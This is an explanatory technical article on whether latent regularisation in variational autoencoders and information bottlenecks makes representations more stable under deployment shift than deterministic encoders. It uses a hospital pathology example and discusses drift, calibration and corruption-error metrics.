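# Does latent regularisation make learned representations more stable under deployment shift than deterministic encoders?

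## Deterministic encoders, probabilistic encoders and deployment shift

Latent regularisation is a family of training methods that constrain the vectors a neural network computes between its input and output. The best-known methods, variational autoencoders and information bottlenecks, train a network to output a probability distribution over these vectors and add a penalty that grows as the distribution departs from a simple reference. Researchers who favour these methods often claim that the resulting vectors change less than ordinary ones when deployment data differ from training data. The usual reasoning is that the penalty removes incidental detail about the input, and that most of what changes between training and deployment is incidental detail.

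### Encoder, representation and head

For example, hospital A might train a classifier on its own scanned tissue slides to predict whether a slide contains a tumour. The largest part of the model, the encoder, turns an image x into a vector z of, say, 256 numbers, called the representation or latent. A much smaller part, the head, computes the probability of a tumour from z. The head can be as simple as a weighted sum of the 256 numbers, squashed to lie between 0 and 1. Because the head has no access to the image, it can't use information that the encoder leaves out of z, but anything the encoder keeps can affect its prediction.

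An ordinary encoder is deterministic, so it maps a given image to the same vector every time, in training and in use. Suppose Hospital B adopts the model. Its scanner renders colours a little differently and its laboratory stains the tissue for longer, so the same piece of tissue yields a different image and hence a different z. The head was fitted to Hospital A's vectors and may misclassify the new one. Deployment shift is the general name for such a difference between training data and data in use. Drift is the distance z moves when the correct label does not change, and the next section shows how to measure it.

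Real encoders do record where a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined which images ten large pathology models placed close together in representation space. In nine of the ten, an image's 200 nearest neighbours depended more on the medical centre than on the type of cancer. A head can pick up this information about the centre, but it can also learn to ignore the directions in z that carry it, so the result alone does not prove that diagnoses fail at a new centre.

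### How a probabilistic encoder works

The probabilistic encoder in its usual form goes back to Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. For each coordinate of z, the network outputs two numbers, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which together define a Gaussian. During training the computer then draws a random number ε from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and computes

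z = μ + σε.

Suppose one coordinate for a slide has μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. A draw of ε = −0.8 gives z = 0.6. When the slide next appears in training, a draw of ε = 1.2 gives z = 1.6, and the head is trained to give the correct output for both values. Writing the sample as z = μ + σε keeps the randomness in ε, outside the network, so ordinary gradient training can adjust μ and σ.

The penalty comes on top of the noise. It is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, in nats (or in bits, if one takes logarithms to base 2). It equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The reference distribution, called the prior, is usually the standard normal, and for a single coordinate the formula is

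KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats. The nonzero mean contributes 0.5, and the Gaussian being narrower than the prior contributes 0.32. For a vector of independent coordinates, the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each coordinate.

This formula penalises high precision. If σ shrinks to 0.01 while μ stays at 1, the penalty rises to about 4.6 nats, and it has no upper limit as σ approaches zero. The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, but if every slide gets those values, z carries no information about any slide, which is called posterior collapse. Any fair comparison of encoders has to check for it.

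### The two basic objectives

A variational autoencoder needs no labels. It pairs the encoder with a decoder, a network that rebuilds the image from z, and training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's Gaussian for image x, p(z) is the prior, p(x|z) is the probability the decoder gives to the original image, and E is an average over draws of z. The reconstruction term rewards a z from which the decoder can reconstruct the slide, including its stain. The KL term penalises q(z|x) for moving away from the prior. Kingma and Welling gave the two terms equal weight. The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a penalty weight β, usually larger than one.

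The variational information bottleneck of Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, puts the label where the autoencoder has the image. Training minimises

E[−log q(y|z)] + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

The letters p and q swap roles here, so p(z|x) is the encoder and q(y|z) is the head, while r(z) is the prior. The prediction term rewards a head that puts high probability on the correct label y. The KL term rewards a z that reveals little about which image produced it, because its average over the training images is an upper bound on the mutual information between x and z, which measures how much knowing one tells us about the other. Alemi and colleagues treat the variational autoencoder as the special case β = 1 of an unsupervised version of their method.

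The choice of objective matters a good deal for Hospital B. Under the bottleneck, encoding stain colour that does not help predict the tumour increases the KL penalty without improving the prediction, so the objective favours discarding it. An autoencoder needs the colour to reconstruct the pixels. Although both models have "a KL penalty to a standard normal prior", there is no reason to expect them to discard the same information.

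### What actually runs after training

Many users switch the noise off after training. In *Var-JEPA*, Gögl and Yau (2026) build a probabilistic version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture, which trains encoders to predict the representation of one part of an input from that of another. For prediction tasks, they use only the means μ. Alemi and colleagues normally averaged over twelve draws of z, but in their robustness tests they also ran their classifiers with every σ set to zero and found no noticeable difference.

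An encoder used this way is a fixed function, μ(x). At Hospital B it would be as deterministic as the ordinary encoder it replaces, so the comparison is between two training procedures. Any extra stability must already be in the trained weights. This rules out the popular explanation that a probabilistic encoder is more stable because it maps each image to a distribution that masks small changes in the image, since at deployment the encoder outputs a single point.

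Any benefit from latent regularisation may not be in the encoder's weights. The head also trained on noisy vectors, so it may have become tolerant of small movements in z. *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about the decoder. It describes a variational autoencoder as a deterministic one with Gaussian noise added to the decoder's input, and treats that noise as a key factor in smoothing the decoder. So a model can keep its accuracy at Hospital B while its representations move as much as any other model's.

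### Noise, the KL penalty and the overall distribution

Papers in this area often don't distinguish between sampling noise, the KL penalty and a penalty on the overall distribution of latents. A model can use any one of these without the others.

An encoder that sets its own noise level tends to make the noise negligible if nothing penalises this. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that the encoder can either shrink its variances until each Gaussian is nearly a point or push the means so far apart that the noise no longer blurs them. Alemi and colleagues observed the shrinking, with σ approaching zero as β did. A designer can prevent both without a KL term. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) restricts every latent value to the range from −1 to 1 and then adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size, which leaves no penalty weight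 to tune.

A deterministic autoencoder can keep part of the KL penalty. If σ is held constant in the formula above, the only term that still varies is ½μ², which penalises the squared length of the vector. Ghosh and colleagues fix σ, then remove the noise and regularise the decoder directly, for instance by penalising large weights or steep gradients. The resulting deterministic autoencoder, which keeps the length penalty, generated images comparable to or better than those of the variational models. They tested the quality of generated samples, not stability under shift, but their work shows that deterministic models can also be regularised, so a fair deterministic baseline should include regularisation.

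A penalty on the overall distribution ignores individual images and looks at the whole population of latents. One example is SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun proposed in 2025. It projects a batch of vectors onto random directions and tests whether each projection looks like a sample from a standard normal. It needs no σ and no sampling, so it works on a deterministic encoder. Gögl and Yau relate it to the KL penalty through a known identity:

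average of KL(q(z|x) ‖ prior) = KL(q(z) ‖ prior) + I(x; z),

where q(z) is the distribution of latents pooled over all inputs and I(x; z) is the mutual information between input and latent. The per-image penalty therefore does two jobs: it shapes the pool, and it limits how much each z reveals about its image. SIGReg does only the shaping. An encoder could arrange its vectors in a perfect Gaussian cloud and still record the make of the scanner in every one of them. If latent regularisation helps at Hospital B because it makes the encoder forget, SIGReg on its own should do little; if the benefit comes from keeping the latents at a standard scale and spread, SIGReg should do about as well as the full penalty.

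### Kinds of deployment shift

"Deployment shift" covers situations that affect an encoder in very different ways. In the table, P(x) is the distribution of images, P(y) is the distribution of labels, and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given an image.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays | At Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs, same labelling rule | P(x) | P(y\|x) | A different scanner gives darker images |
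| Changed class frequencies | P(y) | P(x\|y) | 30% of slides contain a tumour, up from 10% |
| Changed relation between input and label | P(y\|x) | Possibly P(x) | A new guideline reclassifies borderline growths |
| Inputs outside the training range | x lies where training had no examples | Nothing one can count on | The laboratory uses a stain Hospital A never had |

Authors use different names for a scanner change that alters the images but not the tissue or its diagnosis. Machine-learning texts usually call changed inputs "covariate shift". Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use "acquisition shift" when the equipment causes the change, as when a model developed on high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scans is used on scans from conventional 1.5-tesla machines. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a survey, classifies scanner differences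 as "conditional shift", because tumours of a given kind look different on the new device.

A change in class frequencies does not require a change to the encoder. Suppose a slide's appearance is four times as likely with a tumour as without one. If 10% of slides contain tumours, the probability that this one does is about 31%; if 30% do, it is about 63%. The image and z are the same in both cases. Strictly, P(y|x) has changed too, but only because the base rate did. The head should therefore be adjusted for the new tumour prevalence. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that a correction that works for acquisition shift will fail under a change in prevalence, so it proposes identifying the type of shift as well as detecting it.

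When the relation between input and label changes, a previously correct label becomes wrong, even for an image the encoder represents well. The survey ranks this as the most severe form of shift. Even a change of annotators can cause it. Castro and colleagues note that a model trained on hand-drawn tumour outlines learns to reproduce that drawing process rather than the true underlying anatomy.

Inputs outside the training range are an extreme case of changed inputs, but they deserve a separate entry because the training loss did not directly constrain the encoder there. Real deployments also mix different kinds of shift. In Castro and colleagues' MRI example, the research patients were mostly older, so brain appearance and the frequency of tumour types change along with the scanner.

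### Where the claim came from

Kingma and Welling reported that surplus latent dimensions did not cause overfitting, and credited the regularising effect of their objective. But overfitting concerns new images from the same source, and they did not discuss changed data. Alemi and colleagues later tested robustness and found their bottleneck classifiers harder to fool than deterministic ones. Their test used adversarial images, which an algorithm had altered slightly, one by one, to force a mistake. A new scanner alters every image in much the same way and without targeting the model's weaknesses, so the result applies to deployment shift only by analogy.

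The theory came from Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. They define a nuisance n as anything that affects the input x and is statistically independent of the label y. If z retains all the information in x about y, and n reaches z only through x, they prove that

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y).

The right-hand side is the surplus, the information z holds about the image beyond what the label requires. If the surplus is zero, z can hold no information about any nuisance. This is the best argument for the claim, but it depends heavily on the nuisance being independent of the label. If Hospital A sends its suspicious cases to its better scanner, the scanner's signature predicts the label, and keeping it is useful to an encoder even under the penalty.

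Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017) tested changed inputs directly in *DARLA*. They trained a β-VAE on images that an agent collected by acting at random, froze the encoder, and trained a control policy on its output in one environment. They then ran that policy without further training in environments that looked different. These policies lost less performance than the baselines. Higgins and colleagues attribute the gain to disentanglement, meaning that separate coordinates of z track separate factors such as the object and the colour of the room. This mechanism differs from forgetting, and they caution that a higher β can discard details the task needs, especially ones that occupy few pixels.

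The claim remains appealing partly because latent regularisation would provide robustness without data from the new site. The obvious alternative is to train the encoder on the variation in advance, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) does for pathology models, but this requires matched pieces of tissue under several stains and scanners. Newer architectures have also reopened the question of whether encoders should be probabilistic. Gögl and Yau argue that the standard joint-embedding design is a deterministic special case of a variational model, with training heuristics used in place of an explicit penalty. They also argue that the full variational model prevents collapse and adds uncertainty estimates.

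Other work from 2026 makes similar-sounding claims about different disturbances. *SegReg* (2026), on medical image segmentation, argues that pulling latents towards a fixed reference distribution reduces "representational drift", meaning change in the latents between training stages. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), on image generators, accepts that a stronger KL penalty can make the latent space less sensitive to sampling errors, but argues that it also limits what the latents can express and blurs the reconstructions.

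## Measuring whether a representation is stable

At Hospital B, an encoder's vectors may move a long way without changing any diagnosis, because they move in directions that don't affect the head's output. They may also hardly move while the diagnoses go wrong. Anyone comparing a regularised encoder with a deterministic one therefore has to choose a measure of stability first, based on how the hospital will use the model.

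| Measure | Data it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: how far z moves when the scanner changes and the tissue does not | The same tissue on both scanners, no labels | Many heads will share the encoder, including some that nobody has built yet |
| Accuracy with the head frozen | Labelled slides from Hospital B, for testing | Hospital B will run the model as delivered |
| Accuracy with a refitted head | Labelled slides from Hospital B, for fitting and testing | Hospital B can label some slides and retrain the head |
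| Calibration: whether stated confidence matches accuracy | Labelled slides from Hospital B, for testing | Someone acts on the probability, for instance by sending doubtful slides to a second pathologist |

### Drift

As a formula, drift is the mean squared distance between an encoder's vectors for the original input and the shifted one:

D = E ‖φ(x⁺) − φ(x)‖².

Here φ(x) is the encoder's vector for image x, x⁺ is an image of the same tissue from the new scanner, and E is an average over slides. If one slide's vector changes from (1, 2) to (1, 4), that slide contributes 4 to the average. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) uses this definition with x⁺ = x + n, where n is a random change that imitates deployment.

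If a probabilistic encoder uses its means at deployment, φ(x) should be μ(x). Comparing two random draws of z instead, with 256 coordinates and σ = 0.5 in each, would add 256 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 128 to the expected squared distance through sampling alone, which could easily hide the effect of a change of scanner.

The formula requires paired images, and few hospitals have them. *SCORPION* (2025) provides a public set for pathology, with the same tissue patches imaged on five scanners. Hou and Huang (2026) used it in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* to learn a correction that maps one scanner's vectors towards another's. The correction cut the average distance between scanners' vectors by 16.3–38.5% without changing the encoder. Low drift in a finished system therefore need not come from the encoder, so a test of latent regularisation should measure drift before any such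 correction.

Without pairs, one can compare the full set of training vectors with the full set of deployment vectors. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) does this for each class using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors, and then averages over classes. Computing the distance within each class keeps a change in class frequencies from registering as movement. But Hospital B also has different patients, and this method can't separate their effect from the scanner's. It can also miss movement, because individual vectors can swap positions without changing the set's mean or covariance.

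### What drift guarantees about the head

Suppose the head's output h(z) never changes by more than L times the distance z moves. Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz, and L is in effect its steepest slope. For every slide, then, the output changes by at most L‖φ(x⁺) − φ(x)‖. Squaring this and averaging over slides gives the bound that Rajput proves:

E |h(φ(x⁺)) − h(φ(x))|² ≤ L² D.

With L = 0.1 and D = 4, the mean squared change in output is at most 0.04, so the root-mean-square change is at most 0.2. The bound holds for every head whose slope stays below L, so drift is a suitable measure for an encoder that many heads will share.

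Rajput reads the theorem as showing that drift can affect every such head, but the inequality gives a bound in only one direction. High drift is a warning that some head could go wrong, but the head in use may be fine.

Low drift doesn't make predictions correct, either. The bound compares the outputs on the old and new scans and doesn't involve the true label. An encoder in posterior collapse maps every slide to the same vector, so D = 0, but its head can do no better than always predicting the more common class. Even without collapse, a small movement can change the diagnosis of a slide near the decision boundary, and a few slides can move a long way while the average drift stays low.

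In his own experiment on chest X-rays, Rajput measured drift and accuracy separately. He trained the same network in several ways to recognise pneumonia. The drift column gives the mean distance that final-layer vectors moved under added noise, and the last column gives accuracy under the worst of the shifts he tried.

| Training | Drift (distance) | Worst-shift accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.54 | 62.50% |
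| Virtual adversarial training | 13.44 | 81.65% |
| Penalty on sensitivity in all directions | 9.70 | 69.23% |

Virtual adversarial training penalises changes in the prediction under small input perturbations chosen to change that prediction. Both methods beat plain training on both measures, but the one with less drift was 12 points less accurate than the other. Each method had only one training run, so the exact gaps are unreliable. The distances are also raw, which makes them hard to compare between networks.

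### The scaling problem

Suppose an encoder has a drift of 4, and the mean squared distance between the vectors of two different slides is 40. Halving every coordinate divides squared distances by four, so drift falls to 1 and the mean squared distance between slides falls to 10. Doubling the head's weights to compensate keeps every prediction the same, even though drift has fallen by 75%. The bound above doesn't change either, because L doubles and L²D remains 0.04.

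The KL penalty pulls every mean towards zero, while a deterministic encoder with no length penalty can settle at any scale. Differences in raw drift between the two therefore partly reflect differences in scale, and this favours the penalised encoder regardless of how either responds to shifted images.

The remedy is to divide by the spread of the representation:

normalised drift = E ‖φ(x⁺) − φ(x)‖² / E ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²,

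where x and x′ are two different slides drawn at random from Hospital A. In the example the ratio is 0.1 both before and after halving. It has a plain reading, too: in squared distance, changing the scanner moves a vector a tenth as far as swapping the slide for another one. A ratio near 1 would mean that the scanner matters as much as the slide.

Rajput instead divides the squared movement at each layer by the mean squared length of the vectors, then averages over layers. This also cancels the halving, but length depends on where the origin lies. Adding 100 to every coordinate would drive the score towards zero, even though a head with an adjusted intercept would make the same predictions as before. A KL penalty centres the latents near the origin and ordinary training need not, so this score can make the penalised encoder look less stable by comparison. Normalising by distances between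 slides avoids this problem.

When labels are available, it is more informative to compare drift with the distance between classes than with the overall spread. If most of the spread of 40 comes from differences between patients, and the centres of the tumour and non-tumour slides are only 5 apart in squared distance, then a drift of 4 is large. *Learning to Test* (2026), a paper on detecting instability in dynamic systems, gives a formal version for a test that uses latent vectors to estimate how often a system violates a requirement. A drift of size δ in the distribution of latents can shift the estimated violation rate by at most δ divided by the distance between the two classes, so the test tolerates more drift when the classes are further apart.

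Some measures avoid the scaling problem by ignoring scale, but they can miss changes that matter to the head. *Fubini Study geometry of representation drift in high dimensional data* (2026) uses a projective metric, which treats vectors that differ only by a scale factor as the same point. The metric therefore ignores a vector's length, which a head may well use. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well the arrangement of vectors relative to one another survives a shift, with a score of 1 meaning that it is fully preserved. CKA ignores rotation and rescaling, and because it first subtracts the mean of each set of vectors, it also ignores any movement that all vectors share. If Hospital B's scanner moved every vector by the same amount, CKA would be 1 even though the frozen head received inputs unlike any in its training.

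Even a well-normalised drift can't replace a test of accuracy. In Rajput's speech-recognition experiment, a model trained with a penalty had a lower normalised drift than a second run of ordinary training (0.38 compared with 1.10), but it got more words wrong (14.63% compared with 13.91%).

### Freezing the head and refitting it

The frozen-head test trains the encoder and head at Hospital A, fixes both, and measures accuracy on labelled slides from Hospital B, which copies what happens when Hospital B installs the model unchanged. The refitted-head test keeps the encoder fixed, trains a new head on some of Hospital B's labelled slides, and measures accuracy on the rest.

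Suppose two encoders both score 92% at Hospital A and 78% at Hospital B with frozen heads. After the heads are refitted on labelled slides from Hospital B, one encoder reaches 90% there and the other only 80%. The first encoder still separated tumours from healthy tissue, but the old head's decision boundary was in the wrong place. The second lost some of this distinction, or at least no longer encoded it in a form that a simple head could use. A hospital with enough labelled slides to refit the head should prefer the first encoder, even though the two score the same on the frozen test.

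A KL penalty could plausibly help on the frozen-head test and hurt on the new-head test. Discarding detail may keep the frozen head's inputs similar to those it was trained on, but it may also remove features that a new head would need at Hospital B. Papers that report a "more robust" representation should state which test they used.

Refitting is also affected by the scaling problem. Most people fit the head with a penalty on large weights, which puts an encoder with smaller latents at a disadvantage because its head needs larger weights to produce the same output. Standardising each coordinate on the fitting data, or tuning the penalty separately for each encoder, removes most of this effect. Refitting also can't restore information that the image has lost, so a low score after refitting is not necessarily evidence against the encoder.

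In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders for satellite and aerial images. They trained a linear head on clean images and applied it unchanged to images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third of five cloud levels and 0.15 at the fifth. The ranking of the encoders also changed. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.39 between clean accuracy and accuracy at the third cloud level. For sensor noise at the same level it was 0.05, so the clean ranking was almost no help in predicting the ranking under noise.

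### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among the slides to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% of its answers are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts predictions into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N the total. If 60 of 100 slides have a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other 40 have 0.6 for both, the error is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

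A model can become miscalibrated while still ranking cases in the same order. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a controlled study of identical slides on different scanners, in which calibration shifted but AUC stayed largely stable. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random tumour slide above a random healthy one. If a scanner adds the same amount to every score, every probability changes, but the AUC stays the same because the order of the scores does not change.

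A representation that changes little under corruption can make calibration worse. Lehmann and colleagues compared encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images with encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. On clean images, the two groups were equally accurate and equally well calibrated. Under corruption, the satellite group's representations changed less (a CKA of about 0.82, against 0.61), but they lost just as much information about the task and became more overconfident. Across encoders, higher CKA correlated with a larger rise in calibration error in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, though the median correlation was modest (0.39).

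Lehmann and colleagues suggest that a rigid representation keeps the head's confidence roughly fixed while cloud removes the evidence for its answer. They present this as a hypothesis because the results are correlational and come from a single run. Still, it is a reason for caution about using low drift as the goal. When an image loses the information a diagnosis depends on, the representation should move and the confidence should fall.

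### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Much of the evidence on bottleneck classifiers uses two scores from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, to test images at five levels of severity. With E(s,c) for a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and B(s,c) for the error rate of a fixed baseline model, the corruption error is

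CE(c) = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ B(s,c).

The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average over corruption types. Dividing by the baseline stops the hardest corruptions from dominating. The relative version counts only the error that corruption adds:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [B(s,c) − B(clean)].

Lower is better for both measures, but they can give opposite rankings. In this invented example, the corrupted error is an average over severities for a single corruption.

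| | Clean error | Corrupted error | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 70% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Older model | 30% | 60% | 60/70 = 0.86 | 30/30 = 1.00 |
| Newer model | 20% | 55% | 55/70 = 0.79 | 35/30 = 1.17 |

The newer model makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but its accuracy drops 35 points under corruption, while the older model's drops 30. Something similar happened with real networks between AlexNet (2012) and the later ResNet-50. Clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, and mCE, measured as a percentage of AlexNet's, fell from 100 to 76.7. Hendrycks and Dietterich found no matching improvement in relative mCE, which if anything got slightly worse, so most of the gain in mCE came from better accuracy in general.

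mCE is the right score for a user who cares how many slides the model gets wrong. It is too lenient a test of whether a penalty makes an encoder more stable, because anything that lowers clean error tends to lower mCE too. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), one of the main studies of bottleneck classifiers, reports average corrupted error and mCE, so its results need to be read alongside the clean accuracies.

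Relative CE has the opposite weakness. With ten equally common classes, a collapsed classifier is wrong 90% of the time on both clean and corrupted images, so its relative CE is zero, a perfect score. A fair report therefore gives clean error and both corruption scores. A later section on model size adds effective robustness, which measures whether accuracy under shift exceeds what accuracy on unshifted data predicts.

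The baseline also needs checking. *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2018) reports an mCE of about 85 on corrupted handwritten digits for a variant of the information bottleneck. The baseline is the ordinary variational information bottleneck, so the result shows a 15% improvement of one bottleneck over another and doesn't compare either with a deterministic encoder. At the paper's smallest penalty weight, the best training method also depends on whether mCE or relative mCE is used. One method has an mCE of 84.51 and a relative mCE of 87.84, and another has 84.64 and 85.98.

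### Noticing unusual inputs

Supporters of probabilistic encoders often add that such models "know when they don't know". This is a claim about detecting shift, so it needs a separate test. A model could flag every slide from Hospital B as unusual and still misdiagnose them all, or diagnose them all correctly without flagging any.

The KL penalty for a single input, called the rate, gives the variational information bottleneck a built-in detector of unusual inputs. An image whose latent distribution lies far from the prior has a high rate and is probably unusual. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) tested this detector on small pictures of clothing in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*. Their bottleneck classifier was about as accurate as a deterministic one (92.8% against 92.9%) and better calibrated on ordinary test images. They then mixed in other kinds of images and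 measured how well each model distinguished them from the clothing. The scores below are AUROC, the percentage chance that the detector ranks a random unusual image above a random ordinary one. Guessing would score 50.

| Unusual images | Deterministic | Deterministic, temperature-scaled | Bottleneck, using the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.3 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 73.2 | 88.9 | 92.7 |
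| Clothes flipped left to right | 66.0 | 67.8 | 68.7 |
| Clothes upside down | 85.6 | 92.1 | 89.7 |

The deterministic columns use the entropy of the predicted probabilities as the detector. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's scores by a constant, here 100, after training. The rate beats the plain deterministic model in all four rows, but the deterministic model with temperature scaling does best in two of them. Alemi and colleagues say that temperature scaling remains a powerful method and that it also improved their bottleneck networks.

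The same experiment shows that detecting unusual inputs has little to do with detecting mistakes. When the task was to pick out misclassified clothes from the ordinary test set, the rate scored 84.7, compared with 91.3 for the deterministic model's entropy. Temperature scaling, which helped so much in the table, lowered the entropy's score to 74.7. Stability under shift would mean classifying the upside-down clothes correctly, which the detection scores don't measure for either model.

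The two properties can conflict. The rate depends on the image only through μ and σ, so if neither changes when the scanner does, the rate can't change and the detector can't detect the new scanner. This is dangerous only if the diagnosis depends on what changed. World models, which predict how an environment will evolve, have a similar problem when their latents drift back towards familiar states, as a later section describes.

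A representation should stay put under harmless changes and move under harmful ones. *TabMF* (2026), which learns vectors for whole tables of data, directly tests whether representations move under harmful changes. Over nine prediction tasks with a known shift, the distance between the vectors for training and shifted data had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the published loss of accuracy. Nine tasks are too few to rank one encoder above another, but the same test would suit Hospital B, where one could apply shifts of known harm and check that the representation moves most under those that reduce accuracy most.

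## How a latent penalty changes what an encoder keeps

The argument for the KL penalty is strongest as a chain of causes:

1. Training adds random noise to every latent, so the head must give the right answer for a whole neighbourhood of vectors.
2. The encoder could drown out the noise by making its outputs larger, but the KL penalty makes large outputs expensive.
3. Noise that the encoder can't drown out limits how much information about the image reaches the head.
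4. Under that limit, the encoder drops whatever helps the task least, such as the tint of the stain.

If the tint is also what changes at Hospital B, the representation should remain stable there. Theory and experiment support much of this reasoning. But the latent penalty restricts the head's sensitivity far more directly than the encoder's, and the information that "helps the task least" is the information that correlates least with the label at Hospital A.

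### Sampling noise flattens the head

Suppose the tumour head computes a score a = w·z and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). During training, each coordinate of z carries noise with standard deviation σ. Expand the log loss to second order around the mean μ and average over the noise. The first-order term averages to zero, which leaves

average loss ≈ loss at μ + ½ σ² p(1 − p) ‖w‖².

The noise acts as a penalty on w, the slope of the head. With σ = 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 2, it adds 0.125 nats to the loss for a slide at p = 0.5, but only 0.005 for a slide at p = 0.99. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking w, or by moving slides so far from the decision boundary that the noise barely changes the loss.

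Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, carry out the same expansion for a decoder. Let Jᵢ be the change in the reconstructed image per unit change in coordinate i of the latent. For squared pixel error, a decoder built from piecewise-linear units and independent noise in each coordinate, the noise adds

½ Σᵢ σᵢ² ‖Jᵢ‖².

A coordinate with a strong effect on the picture therefore needs a small σ. The variance that best balances this term against the KL penalty is σᵢ² = β / (β + ‖Jᵢ‖²). With β = 1, a coordinate with slope ‖Jᵢ‖ = 3 gets a variance of 0.1. A coordinate with no effect on the picture gets a variance of 1, the same as the prior.

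The expansion assumes small noise, which holds best when β is small. On handwritten digits, Kumar and Poole found that their approximation stayed close to the true β-VAE objective over a wide range of β, though the gap grew as β rose. They also trained autoencoders on photographs of faces, replacing the sampling with a version of the formula. The generated faces were about as good and as blurred as those from a β-VAE with the same β. This is fairly direct evidence that the noise works mainly as a penalty on the decoder's slope.

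### The KL penalty makes large outputs expensive

An encoder can easily reduce the effect of fixed-size noise by scaling up its outputs. If the outputs grow tenfold and the head's weights shrink to match, the signal affects the prediction as before, but the noise has only a tenth of its former effect.

The KL penalty closes off this route. With a standard normal prior and σ = 1, the formula for one coordinate reduces to

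KL = ½ (μ² + 1 − 1 − ln 1) = ½ μ².

Summed over all coordinates, this is ½‖μ‖², half the squared length of the mean vector, so multiplying the outputs by ten multiplies the penalty by a hundred.

To see how much this reduces accuracy, suppose tumour and healthy slides are equally common, and the encoder uses a single coordinate, with tumour slides at +m, healthy slides at −m and σ = 1. The last column gives the error rate of the best possible head given one noisy sample.

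| m | KL per slide (nats) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.13% |

Most encoders also learn σ, so they can shrink the noise instead of enlarging the means, but this adds to the penalty too. If the mean square of μ is k times the noise variance σ², the average penalty is at least ½ ln(1 + k) nats, whatever scale the encoder uses. At the scale that gives this minimum, each halving of σ adds one bit. The encoder can still be as precise as the task justifies, but any added precision raises the minimum penalty.

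Putting the best noise level back into the autoencoder's objective removes σ altogether. Kumar and Poole arrive at a deterministic loss, which for independent noise in each coordinate is

½‖x − g(μ)‖² + (β/2)‖μ‖² + (β/2) Σᵢ ln(1 + ‖Jᵢ‖²/β),

where g is the decoder. Larger means allow flatter slopes and smaller means require steeper ones, so between them the last two terms set the scale of the latent space.

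The logarithm makes this a gentle penalty on steep decoders. With β = 1, the penalty for a slope of 10 is about 2.3, whereas with fixed noise of unit variance it would be 50. The difference arises because an encoder with learned noise can reduce that noise wherever the decoder is steep. For small slopes, the last term reduces to half the sum of the squared slopes, and β cancels. This is the gradient penalty that Ghosh and colleagues had added to their deterministic autoencoders on heuristic grounds. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) generalises the analysis and finds that raising β affects the decoder's slopes in the same way as assuming noisier pixels.

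Independent noise may also produce the disentanglement that Higgins and colleagues credited for their results in *DARLA*. Rotating the latent space leaves a standard normal prior unchanged, but it changes noise that has a different size in each coordinate. Kumar and Poole show that such noise pushes the decoder towards orthogonal slopes, so that each coordinate changes the picture in a different way. Their analysis describes the best solution, though, and they acknowledge earlier findings that β-VAEs reach different disentanglement scores with different random seeds.

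### Latent noise and the encoder's own sensitivity

Drift depends on how steeply the encoder's output changes with the image. The noise enters after the encoder, so it penalises the slope of the part of the model that follows. The KL term limits the size of μ, but μ can stay small and still change steeply with the image.

Two encoders can have the same KL penalty but differ in how far a small input shift moves their means. For example, an encoder could have μ(x) = sin(2πkx) and constant σ, with a single input x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mean square of μ is ½ for every positive whole number k, so the KL penalty is the same. But when x shifts by 0.01, μ moves by at most about 0.06 if k = 1 and by as much as 1.41 if k = 25.

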